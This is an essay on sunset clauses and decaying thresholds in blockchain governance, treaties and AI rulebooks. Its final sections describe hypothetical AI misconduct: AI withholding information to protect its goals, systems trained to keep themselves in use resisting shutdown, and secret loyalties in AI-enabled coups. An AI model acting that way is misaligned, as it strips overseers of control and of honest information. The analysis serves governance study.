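The Polkadot Wiki gives an example with 100 tokens in existence. One account votes in favour with 10 tokens and a multiplier of four, which makes 40 votes. Another votes against with 5 tokens and a multiplier of two, which makes 10 votes. A third abstains with 20 tokens. Approval is 40 out of 50 votes, or 80 percent, and support is 30 out of 100 tokens, or 30 percent.

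On the Root track, the approval threshold falls to 80 percent on day 4, but the support threshold takes 11.2 days to fall to 30 percent, and the proposal first meets both at that point. If the third account had not voted at all, support would have been 10 percent and the proposal would have had to wait 22.4 days. Abstaining instead of not voting can therefore speed up a change by about eleven days.

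Once a proposal meets both thresholds, it must stay above them for a full confirmation period, which starts over if the proposal drops below either one. Subsquare, a website for Polkadot voting, lists a one-day confirmation period for the Wish For Change track, which lets voters endorse a change without enacting it and has criteria similar to Root's. With a one-day period, the proposal in the example would pass after 12.2 days.

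Suppose opponents react during that day by adding 3 tokens locked for 224 days, which count as 18 votes. Approval falls to 40 out of 68, or 58.8 percent. The threshold is then about 62.5 percent, so the proposal drops out of confirmation. But the threshold keeps falling and reaches 58.8 percent after 15.1 days. The proposal then enters confirmation again and passes a day later. The opponents have delayed it by about four days. To stop it for good, they would need at least as many votes as its supporters.

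### What the confirmation period prevents

A confirmation period helps protect against a brief surge of votes near the deadline, when the thresholds are lowest. Without one, a large holder could wait until the last minute of day 28, cast enough votes to pass the proposal and leave opponents no time to respond. Bifrost, a blockchain project that uses the same system, gives this reason for its confirmation period. A proposal that first meets the thresholds just before the deadline must keep meeting them for the full period, while people can still vote.

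The same rule also lets opponents win late. After day 28, the network rejects a proposal as soon as it falls below a threshold, so a large holder can defeat it by voting against it in the last minutes of confirmation. A mistaken rejection is easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because supporters can resubmit the proposal as often as they like, whereas money the network has paid out is hard to recover.

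The protection depends on opponents noticing in time. ChaosDAO's *RFC-0020* (August 2023), a proposal from a group active in Polkadot's governance, pointed out that the track for the largest treasury payments had a confirmation period of only three hours. That track can now pay out up to 10 million DOT at once. Three hours can pass while many voters are asleep, and the group asked for at least 48 hours.

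Polkadot also requires each new proposal to spend a minimum time in a lead-in period, when people can vote on it but it cannot yet pass. The Polkadot Wiki says this guards against "decision sniping", in which somebody with many tokens proposes a change and passes it before others have had time to look at it. However, the minimum on the Wish For Change track is only two hours.

Arbitrum, another blockchain project, counters late surges in elections to its security council by giving late votes less weight. A vote's weight falls linearly during the later part of the voting period, reaching zero at the deadline. This weakens last-minute surprise votes, but it also weakens the votes of people who have only just learned something important.

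### How Polkadot's voters behave

The best evidence on these thresholds comes from *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026). The three researchers, two of whom work for Parity Technologies, collected 1,824 Polkadot referendums from June 2023 to October 2025. They removed faulty and unusable cases, leaving 952 referendums. Voters approved 591 of these.

The curve that the researchers fitted to a typical referendum implies that about 56 percent of the accounts that eventually vote do so within a week, and 82 percent within two. Even so, the median referendum in the later half of the sample lasted the full 28 days, partly because proposals can pass early but rejected ones always run to the deadline.

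Early voting suggests that most people are not waiting for the thresholds to drop, but it is weak evidence about the largest holders, who have the most influence. The researchers counted accounts, and a few holders own much of the DOT. If two or three of them usually waited until the last week, the count would hardly change, but the results might. In roughly 17 percent of referendums, the official outcome differed from what a majority of the voting accounts wanted. One person can open several accounts, but the figure still indicates how often large holdings and long locks outweigh the number of voters.

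Bhatt and colleagues propose a different rule, which would end the vote, whether the proposal is passing or failing, once the lead is large enough given how many people have voted and how much time remains. The required lead falls to zero at the deadline. They set the rule using the earlier half of the referendums, then replayed the later half to see when the rule would have ended each vote.

| Error rate the rule aims for | Median time saved | Decisions that differed from the final majority of accounts |
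|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0 days | 11.6% |
| 5% | 20.0 days | 5.2% |
| 2% | 15.0 days | 1.7% |
| 1% | 11.5 days | 1.3% |

With a 2 percent target, the median referendum would have ended on day 11, after about 60 percent of its eventual voters had taken part. The replay assumes that people would have voted at the same times under the new rule. But the researchers warn that a minority too small to win early might wait until the required lead had shrunk, then vote together and end the referendum in its own favour. They suggest testing the rule on a random subset of low-stakes referendums.

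The data and the replay don't show whether falling thresholds raise turnout or change which proposals pass. Testing this would require a comparison with similar referendums under fixed thresholds, but all of these referendums used falling ones.

### Bitcoin wallets that need fewer keys over time

A group can set up a Bitcoin wallet so that spending requires signatures from several keys. If three business partners require all three, no partner can take the money alone, but losing a single key makes the money permanently inaccessible. A decaying multisignature wallet lowers the number of required signatures after a delay. *Decaying Multisig*, from the documentation for a product called Smart Vaults, describes a wallet that requires three of three keys at first, two after a year and one after five years.

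The delay relies on a timelock, a condition that prevents a way of spending from working before a certain time. A wallet that falls from three keys to two could work like this:

1. The partners create an address with two ways to spend. Three signatures work at any time, and two work once the coins have been there for 10,000 blocks. A new Bitcoin block appears about every ten minutes, so this takes roughly ten weeks.
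2. Somebody pays coins into the address. The block that records the payment starts the clock for those coins, and a later payment has a clock of its own.
3. If two partners try to spend the coins too soon, the computers on the network reject the transaction.
4. After 10,000 blocks, the computers accept two signatures. As Nunchuk's *Miniscript 101* explains, a timelock that has run out does not come back, so this option stays open.
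5. If the partners send the coins to a new address of the same kind, or back to the old one, the clock starts again from zero.

The developers' tests for Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, include a more gradual version, which lowers the requirement from four of four keys to one of four in three stages. The script has seven conditions, four signatures and three dates, and always requires any four of them. Each date that passes meets one condition, so the script needs one fewer signature.

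These dates are fixed points in the blockchain's future, about four years apart, and don't depend on when coins arrive. Sending the coins back to the same address would not postpone them, so the owners would need a new address with later dates.

Before such scripts were easy to write, owners could get a similar result by signing a transaction that would become valid only at a later block. *Decaying multi signature* lists as drawbacks that every party has to sign a new transaction for each deposit and store all of them safely.

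### Lost keys and patient thieves

Unchained, a company that sells Bitcoin storage, says in its guide *Examining the tradeoffs of miniscript timelock wallets* that these wallets have come to market mainly because people want to be able to recover from losing keys. If one partner's key burns in a house fire, the other two can wait ten weeks and then spend the coins without it.

A decaying threshold can also help a thief. Somebody who has copied two of the three keys can't take anything from an ordinary three-of-three wallet, but can empty the decaying one if the partners let the deadline pass. If the wallet eventually requires only one key, a thief needs to copy only one and wait. Owners must therefore move the coins before each deadline, which nostr.at's *What is Nostr?* describes as refreshing them. Each time, they pay a transaction fee and need every key holder to sign.

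The risk is smaller than it sounds if the alternative is a plain two-of-three wallet, which a thief with two keys could empty at once. A wallet that requires three keys at first and two later is never less secure than a plain two-of-three wallet, and it protects careful owners better.

In this design, the three-key requirement expires unless all three owners renew it by moving the coins. After it expires, any two keys are enough. The clock measures the time since the owners last acted together, which is more informative than the age of the arrangement. The owners can keep the higher threshold indefinitely while all three are present and agree, but if one dies or loses a key, nobody can renew it and the threshold falls, as the owners intended.

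Because renewal must be unanimous, any owner can also let the high threshold lapse by refusing to sign. Smart Vaults recommends a falling threshold for company boards, where spending might require 67 percent of the directors at first and 51 percent later, so that a few directors cannot keep the funds locked. But two partners who want to cheat a third can use the same delay, because the threshold falls whether or not the third partner has good reason to object. They can refuse to refresh the coins, wait ten weeks and spend the money over the third partner's objection.

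The result changes if one person can postpone the date. *Is there a good standard for time-decaying multisigs?*, a question on an Ethereum developers' forum, describes a wallet that needs two of three keys until a set date and one of three afterwards, and lets any signer postpone the date. The writer argues that this is as safe as an ordinary two-of-three wallet as long as somebody keeps postponing the date, and that an owner who loses two keys can still recover the money if nobody else knows any of the keys. But a single hostile key holder could postpone the date forever, so the threshold would never drop and the deadlock it was meant to end would continue.

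Poinsot (2023), a Bitcoin developer, suggests adding an outside key holder as well as lowering the threshold. In his example, an organisation has five key holders, and any three of them can spend its coins. If the coins don't move for a year, a notary becomes a sixth key holder, and any three of the six can spend. After three more months, any two can. If three of the five members lose their keys, the other two can still spend with the notary's help, but in the last stage the notary and one member could also spend the coins against the wishes of the other four. The members can prevent this by moving the coins within the year.

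### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Until 2022, miners added blocks to Ethereum by racing to solve puzzles with powerful computers, and earned new coins for each block. The developers planned from early on to replace this with proof of stake, in which people who lock up coins as a deposit take turns adding blocks. Miners would lose their income, so they had a strong reason to keep the old system running. In 2015 the developers therefore added code, which became known as the difficulty bomb, that would eventually make mining too slow to be worth using.

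Ethereum's software adjusted the difficulty of the puzzle after each block to keep blocks about 13 seconds apart. The bomb added an extra amount, which Haynes, Klopfenstein and Nag describe as doubling every 100,000 blocks. For block number n, it was:

extra difficulty = 2^(⌊(n − κ)/100,000⌋ − 2)

The brackets mean rounding down, and κ (kappa) is the number of blocks by which developers had postponed the bomb. At normal speed, 100,000 blocks take about 15 days. For a long time the extra amount was too small to notice because the ordinary adjustment could cancel it out. Once it outgrew the adjustment, the time between blocks increased every few weeks.

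Developers increased κ to postpone the bomb, and everyone installed the new version. The first postponement subtracted 3 million blocks, which undid 30 doublings and cut the extra amount by a factor of about a billion. Spark's *Difficulty Bomb* counts six postponements.

| Upgrade | Date | Total postponement (κ) | Time added at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | 16 October 2017 | 3.0 million blocks | 15 months |
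| Constantinople | 28 February 2019 | 5.0 million | 10 months |
| Muir Glacier | 2 January 2020 | 9.0 million | 20 months |
| London | 5 August 2021 | 9.7 million | 3½ months |
| Arrow Glacier | 9 December 2021 | 10.7 million | 5 months |
| Gray Glacier | 30 June 2022 | 11.4 million | 3½ months |

Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge. This ended mining on the main network, so the difficulty bomb had nothing left to slow down.

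### Whether the bomb forced decisions

Cryptonewz (2019) reports that the time between blocks rose above 30 seconds before the first postponement and above 20 seconds before the second. At 30 seconds, miners found fewer than half as many blocks a day as usual, and their earnings fell accordingly. Inaction hurt them along with everyone else, so they had little to gain by resisting an upgrade. By contrast, when a business tax credit expired, only the companies that claimed it lost out.

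In the first two postponements, the deadline also prompted the developers to reconsider miners' rewards. Removing the slowdown meant that miners would produce new coins faster, and the developers used both upgrades to cut the reward for each block, from five coins to three and then to two. Ethereum Magicians' *difficulty-bomb*, a list of discussions on the developers' forum, shows three competing proposals in August 2018 to delay the bomb, reduce the reward or do both. Congress similarly used a renewal in 1989 to repair the research credit.

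The later postponements look routine, since Muir Glacier, Arrow Glacier and Gray Glacier changed only the bomb's timing. Muir Glacier was necessary because the bomb returned sooner than developers had expected, and block times rose from 13.1 to 14.3 seconds in a little over six weeks. The bomb's timing depends on block number rather than calendar date, and its effect also depends on how much computing power miners are using. *EIP-5133*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal for the last postponement, calls precise increases in block times "very difficult to predict".

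The developers scheduled the bomb around their estimate of when proof of stake would be ready, rather than the other way round. The August 2021 postponement aimed for a switch by that December. When they missed that target, Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021), in *EIP-4345*, moved the bomb to June 2022 and wrote that it "can be delayed further" if the new system was still not ready. The developers expected the final version to cause delays of a tenth of a second by mid-September, so the Merge arrived just as the slowdown was due to become noticeable. The shorter extensions near the end may have kept up some pressure to finish, but they could equally reflect better estimates as the work neared completion.

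The difficulty bomb was probably more useful for keeping everyone's software up to date. People who did nothing would have been left on a network that was slowing to a stop, so Ethereum's users got used to installing upgrades together. Existing rules normally have the advantage of continuing by default, and the bomb removed that advantage.

The difficulty bomb did not stop anyone who was determined to keep mining. Ethereum Classic, a smaller network that had split from Ethereum in 2016, deleted the bomb from its software in 2018 and kept mining. After the Merge, a group of miners did the same and launched a network called EthereumPoW. Both groups could keep using the old rules, but they could not make Ethereum's other users join them. An expiry date in software holds only until the people who run the software agree to remove it. The same limit would apply to AI-enforced rules if people could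 still edit the software.

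## Proposed AI agreements and rulebooks with end dates

Few plans for governing advanced AI explain how their rules would end. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people drafting limits on AI have so far concentrated on the restrictions themselves. A treaty with no exit could keep a limit in force long after the danger has passed, while one with a fixed end date could lift the limit too early. The rulebooks that companies write for their own AI models raise a different problem, because a company can change them at any time.

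### An interim treaty for building AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty, based on Intelsat, for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The draft appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train very large AI models outside it.

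Like Intelsat's first treaty, the draft is an interim agreement. Its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years.

Votes depend on how much of the project each country owns.

| Owner | Share of the project | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
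| Reserved for countries that respect the training limits | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries can, companies cannot |

A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Two thirds of the votes are needed for major decisions, such as amending the treaty, deploying a model or limiting what values the AI may have. The United States could block any of these, but to pass one it would need almost 15 percentage points of the vote from others, nearly all the votes the other founders hold.

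That calculation assumes that every share counts in the total. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and neither those shares nor the reserved 10 percent carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or almost 78 percent, and could pass major decisions by itself. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, which would prevent this. His treaty text leaves that requirement out.

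If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. MacAskill does not say who appoints its members. The appointment is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make it alone, choosing the people whose decision starts the countdown to its own loss of control. The 2045 limit is a useful safeguard because a reluctant committee could delay the date when renegotiation is due, but not indefinitely.

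The draft does not specify whether the interim terms would continue or lapse if the members missed the deadline. The United States would have the least to lose from failed talks in either case. If the terms continued, as Intelsat's did, it would keep its majority and its veto over amendments. If they lapsed, the limits on training outside the project would lapse too, and the United States would gain the most because it would have the most computing power, including half of the project's computers.

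In Intelsat, the United States gave up votes after other countries had begun to catch up. The other founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would have some leverage, since several supply machines or parts that AI chips depend on. He also proposes giving leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. But a five-year wait after AGI gives the leading country time to find substitutes for what its partners supply. A date tied to a lower level of AI ability would let the partners negotiate while they had more to withhold.

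MacAskill is only tentatively in favour of such a project. He worries that it would be an unusual way to govern a technology, that it would make slow or poor decisions, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He calls his specifics "almost certainly off-base" and does not currently plan to take the work further. He wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but puts this last in a list in rough order of importance.

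### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty to prevent this. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research that could make AI more capable.

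The treaty would last indefinitely. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, and only by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them.

A country could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would have no say in the rules, and the remaining members could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

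Scher and colleagues want the halt to be temporary. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. They leave the details open, and the articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. Even if all the conditions were met, the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to agree.

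The case for this default is that a mistaken halt delays benefits, while a mistaken release could kill everyone. That is a strong reason to avoid an automatic lapse, but a weaker reason to let one government block any relaxation, especially if the limits protect that government's position.

The draft contains one real sunset clause. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the head of its technical body could change key limits in an emergency, but the change would need the council's approval after thirty days. Either country could therefore end an emergency change, but not the main limits, by withholding its consent.

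A limit on training calculations can also weaken without anyone voting to change it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, a run of 10^24 calculations would produce AI that would have needed 243 times as many calculations at the start. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as computing.

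### Ending limits by date or by condition

Finke starts from a similar limit on computing power but assumes that China and NATO members have signed the treaty. His paper compares ways to raise the limit in stages or remove it, and rates them based on his own judgement.

| What would relax the limit | Does it track the real risk? | Is it easy to verify? | Does it preserve national sovereignty? | Is there precedent? |
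|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Nothing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Everyone can tell when an end date has arrived, but its arrival is not evidence that AI has become safer. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to train larger models, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments.

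A condition can follow the risk more closely if someone can judge whether it has been met. Governments might ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe is, but they could disagree with its answer or care more about another danger, such as unemployment. A narrower test is easier to apply but also easier to pass for the wrong reasons. Finke describes a safety trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

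People who want to keep the limit could also manipulate a condition. If governments agreed to relax the limit after a year without serious incidents, someone could keep it in force by deliberately causing a single incident.

Finke recommends a treaty that ends after five years, because nobody yet knows the right conditions for relaxing the limit. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and could also observe how the limit affected safety research. The treaty's members would then have to agree on the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

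The members decide, rather than the organisation alone, because some governments will fear AI much more than others. Finke thinks requiring their agreement would guard against conditions that are too lax or too strict. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, any government that wants to resume training can refuse every proposal and let the treaty expire. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would help if the group left out the members most likely to refuse. But those members would probably include the countries with the most advanced AI, and the limit would do little without them.

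Under MIRI's draft, either of two governments can keep the limits by refusing to agree, while under Finke's plan one government may be able to end them the same way. A treaty could avoid both outcomes by continuing the limits after the end date but gradually reducing the share of members needed to relax them. The members would still have to decide how much weight the United States and China would have in that vote.

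The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, shows how an end date can favour a dissatisfied power. The treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any signatory could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. Japan began building much larger battleships in 1937.

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly how quickly a company has built a large AI data centre, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the treaty built one. MIRI's twelve-month notice period is instead meant to give the remaining members time to make sure the departing country cannot build dangerous AI.

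### End dates in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 had a sunset clause under which it would expire in May 2025. The act required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and set up a state office to study how to regulate the technology. In spring 2025, legislators moved the expiry date to July 2027 and narrowed the duty to inform customers. That duty will end unless they renew it again, which gives an advantage to businesses that dislike it. The first renewal still fits Gersen's argument for temporary laws, because legislators corrected a new rule after about a year of experience.

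The European Union's AI Act, also of 2024, gave the European Commission a five-year power to adjust parts of the law, including the amount of computing above which a model faces stricter duties. A sunset clause usually ends a power unless legislators vote to renew it, but this power continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time. Legislators still get a regular opportunity to take the power back. Automatic renewal avoids an accidental gap in the rules, though it puts much less pressure on the Commission to justify itself.

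In May 2025 the United States House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of that year's tax bill. When the ban expired, the states would have regained their powers without having to win a vote in Congress. That default favoured the states, but ten years is a very long time in AI. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Legislators can also change when a rule takes effect. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed its requirements for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027. The delay left the law in place but gave opponents more time to seek changes before those requirements apply.

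### Rulebooks that companies can rewrite

AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Anthropic's, for its Claude models, is *Claude's Constitution*, which calls itself the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several later changes:

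- **September 2025.** A new top level of authority for rules that nobody can override in a conversation, and principles for AI agents that act in the world.
- **October 2025.** More guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, or who rely on the AI emotionally.
- **December 2025.** A section on users under 18.
- **August 2026.** Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers, and the removal of guidance written for older kinds of model.

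Anthropic has replaced its constitution less often. It published the first in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026, after finding that Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). By calling the constitution a "living document", as *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports, the company promises to revise it, but not by any particular date.

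OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change to the Spec and that people from many departments approve the final text. Most updates follow public complaints, problems in testing, changes in company policy or new products. The account mentions no expiry date or compulsory review.

A company can repeal any of its own rules within weeks, good or bad, so deadlock is not the problem. An end date would mainly make the company re-examine rules that nobody was complaining about. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, and later found that they learned to do this in training anyway. A scheduled review might catch such unneeded guidance sooner. It would do little to protect the public if the same company controlled renewal, because the company could let a rule against harmful uses lapse by not renewing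 it.

It is also unclear what happens by default when a rulebook that has already shaped a model expires. Deleting the document would not change the model's behavior unless the company retrained or withdrew the model. A drafter who wanted the rules to end would have to set an end date for the model itself. Companies already retire models on dates they choose. In May 2026 OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT in ninety days, but that decision did not affect developers who used o3 in their own software.

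*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that documents governing AI should state which events make them invalid. For example, an organisation might have to reassess its rules after a large change in the data its AI consults. The idea comes from aviation, where a significant change to a software tool can require new approval and the applicant must prove that a change is harmless. An event can track risk better than a date, but a company that decides for itself whether the event has occurred has an incentive to overlook it.

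### Letting the public choose

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants to take part of this power away from companies. His proposal, which Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, calls a People's AI Constitution Council, would work as follows:

1. A lottery selects 100 representative Americans for two-year terms, which begin after three months of training.
2. Companies, research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions. A public submission needs 100,000 signatures.
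3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models trained on the submissions and reports on the risks.
4. The council chooses three constitutions, which stay in place for two years. The next council can keep, amend or replace them.

A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. A company that did not seek those contracts could ignore all three, although Frazier expects few to give up government business.

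The people in charge of renewal here are better suited to it than those in most of the other proposals. Each council's members are new, did not choose the existing constitutions, and probably have no stake in them. Oklahoma's legislators could avoid a convention by not holding the vote, but a council that meets every two years for this purpose has no such reason not to meet.

Companies would still have considerable influence. They could write many of the candidate constitutions, and industry experts would help prepare the training material. A company could also pick whichever of the three constitutions restricted it least. Frazier does not say what happens if a new council cannot agree. Keeping the old constitutions would be the safe default, because if they lapsed, the government might have no approved models to buy, and the council would be under pressure to accept whatever the companies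 offered.

Frazier has since joined a working group on these questions with Richard Albert, the scholar of constitutional time limits, and others. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) introduces the group's plan. The group sees the ease of amending AI constitutions as an advantage but warns that biased or political groups could capture them. It leaves open what would give any public process the authority to bind a private company.

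### Small systems that stop by default

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford propose very small AI systems that each serve a single community and have limited computing power. They call such a system a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to one place. A Kami stops unless its community renews it, which is the clearest default among the proposals.

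In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) imagines an AI system that answers questions about a county historical society's records. Its charter lasts three years, after which the system shuts down unless the society's board votes to keep it. The records stay where they are even if the system shuts down.

Civic AI, a project that develops the idea, gives an example with a much shorter term. A system helps with flood relief for six weeks, then hands its maps, tests and official records to the local housing office. It does not pass on residents' private conversations, and it deletes personal data after ninety days unless people agree to a transfer. The operators test whether the service can continue without the system before they switch it off.

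The project expects some communities to forget to switch a system off, and some builders to resist when the date arrives. It therefore calls for software that stops running unless somebody confirms that it still has permission. It also warns that a timer is not enough if training has rewarded a system for keeping itself in use.

Cities could apply similar terms to larger systems. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that every contract for AI in public spaces set a schedule for reapproving the system, name an office that can end its use, and state when the city must shut it down and dispose of its data. A city can enforce such terms more easily than a treaty's members can because it can stop paying the supplier.

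Stanger's and Civic AI's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often a board would refuse to renew. American states renew most of the agencies they review, and a historical society that relies on its Kami every day might renew it just as routinely. But a board that refused would lose a convenient search tool, while governments that let MacAskill's treaty lapse could lose their only say over the most powerful AI in the world.

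## Whether rules enforced by AI could be renegotiated without capture

A historical society can switch off its Kami because people control the machine it runs on. If AI systems ran the police and the army, an end date on their powers would work only if those same systems enforced it. Several researchers think such a government is technically possible and could last a very long time.

### How AI could keep a rule in force

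In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that human-level AI would let an institution solve three problems that have ended earlier regimes.

- **Loss of meaning.** Readers of an old law have to guess what its authors would have said about new cases. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed the rule with its authors at length, and consult it when a new case arose. It could keep many copies and compare them. The chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows.
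- **Drift.** AI enforcers would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their values. For hard cases, the institution could restart the original version, give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their answers. It could also reset the systems that do routine work back to a tested state.
- **Defection.** Loyal AI systems would neither join a coup nor stand aside from one.

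In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put the military and police systems under the AI's authority, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original to check on its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's military AI would do.

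Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could store its values and defend itself against rebels. They are less sure that AI can be given the intended values and keep them, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also consider only what an institution could probably do if it already had uncontested military and economic power, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

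The same methods could protect a procedure for change, such as the democratic voting that *AGI and Lock-in* would leave open. The AI enforcers would aim to uphold whatever rules the last valid vote approved, so only the voting procedure would be nearly permanent. Anyone who wanted to control the rules would then try to control what counts as a valid vote. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes a process for revising AI constitutions with public participation, raises the question of who should have custody of the document. Under AI enforcement, the custodian would also decide which votes are valid.

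### From the clock to the handover

In a scheduled renegotiation, somebody has to track the deadline, call the meeting, inform the voters, count the votes and hand over power. AI enforcement could make each of these steps more reliable, but it would also give whoever directs the AI a way to interfere.

AI systems could store the date in many places and start the process without waiting for an official, so a legislature could not ignore it as Oklahoma's did. But anyone who can update the software can move the date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible defence that uses AI chips with an added processor to check whether the chip is following agreed rules. Two rival groups of countries could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock down if the two disagreed. Neither side could then secretly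 change the date, although either could disable the chips by making its own processor disagree.

When the date arrives, AI enforcers could protect the delegates and refuse any order to arrest them. A ruler who wanted to stop the meeting would probably declare an emergency. Portugal bans revising its constitution during an emergency, which makes sense if soldiers might intimidate deputies, but a group that controls the sensors and the AI analysts could invent a threat to invoke such a ban. A drafter could limit the abuse by capping the total delay at a few months.

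Voters could each have an AI adviser to explain the proposals and who would gain from them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends wide access to very capable advisers. If one company or ministry supplied all the advisers, it could sway the result without falsifying a ballot, mainly through what the advisers left out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) distinguish, as economists do, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. They warn that an AI that expects people to rewrite its goals might withhold information to protect those goals. The AI would then have much of the real authority over a decision that formally belongs to voters.

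*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution fearing drift might also keep its AI systems away from arguments that could change their values. Those systems would be poor advisers on whether the values ought to change.

Counting is probably the easiest step to secure, since several independent systems could check the same ballots. The list of voters is harder to secure. If AI systems can vote, whoever can copy them can create a majority. *Persistent Path-Dependence* imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also expects that a dictator with advanced AI would more likely rule a population designed to approve of the regime than one the regime had to suppress. Even an honest count would then renew the dictator's rules every time. To guard against this, a drafter could fix the list of voters well before the vote and make it especially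 hard to change.

Finally, the enforcers have to start obeying the winners. They could do so at a set hour, leaving the losers with no loyal general to call. But if the change requires retraining, the people who carry it out could add instructions of their own. *How to Make the Future Better* summarises an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which identifies three dangers:

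- AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to an institution
- secret loyalties that nobody can detect
- a small group with exclusive access to AI that is useful for a coup

An AI system's secret loyalty to the old rulers is especially dangerous at a handover of power, because the new leaders might not discover that they lack control until they give an order the old rulers oppose. MacAskill recommends thorough testing, security that restricts even senior executives, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

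### Whether a calendar date still means anything

A fixed expiry date is useful only if not too much changes before it arrives. If AI made political and technical change ten times faster, fifteen years would bring as much change as 150 years do now. MacAskill warns that a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If ten years is long enough for this, a first renewal vote in year 20 would come too late.

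MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, or after a certain amount of computing, unless people reauthorise them. Suppose a law ends once the world has done twenty times as much computing as it did in the law's first year. The law lasts a little over four years if computing doubles every year, and just over two if it grows tenfold every year.

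A clock of this kind would speed up along with AI, but the owners of large data centres could manipulate it by running pointless calculations to bring a vote forward, or by hiding some of their computing to delay it. People would still need time to read proposals, campaign and choose delegates, however fast the computers were. A drafter could schedule the vote for whichever comes first, the calendar date or the computing limit, and guarantee a year's notice. If a ruling group could entrench itself within that year, the notice period would be a danger. This is one reason to slow AI development directly, as MacAskill also recommends.

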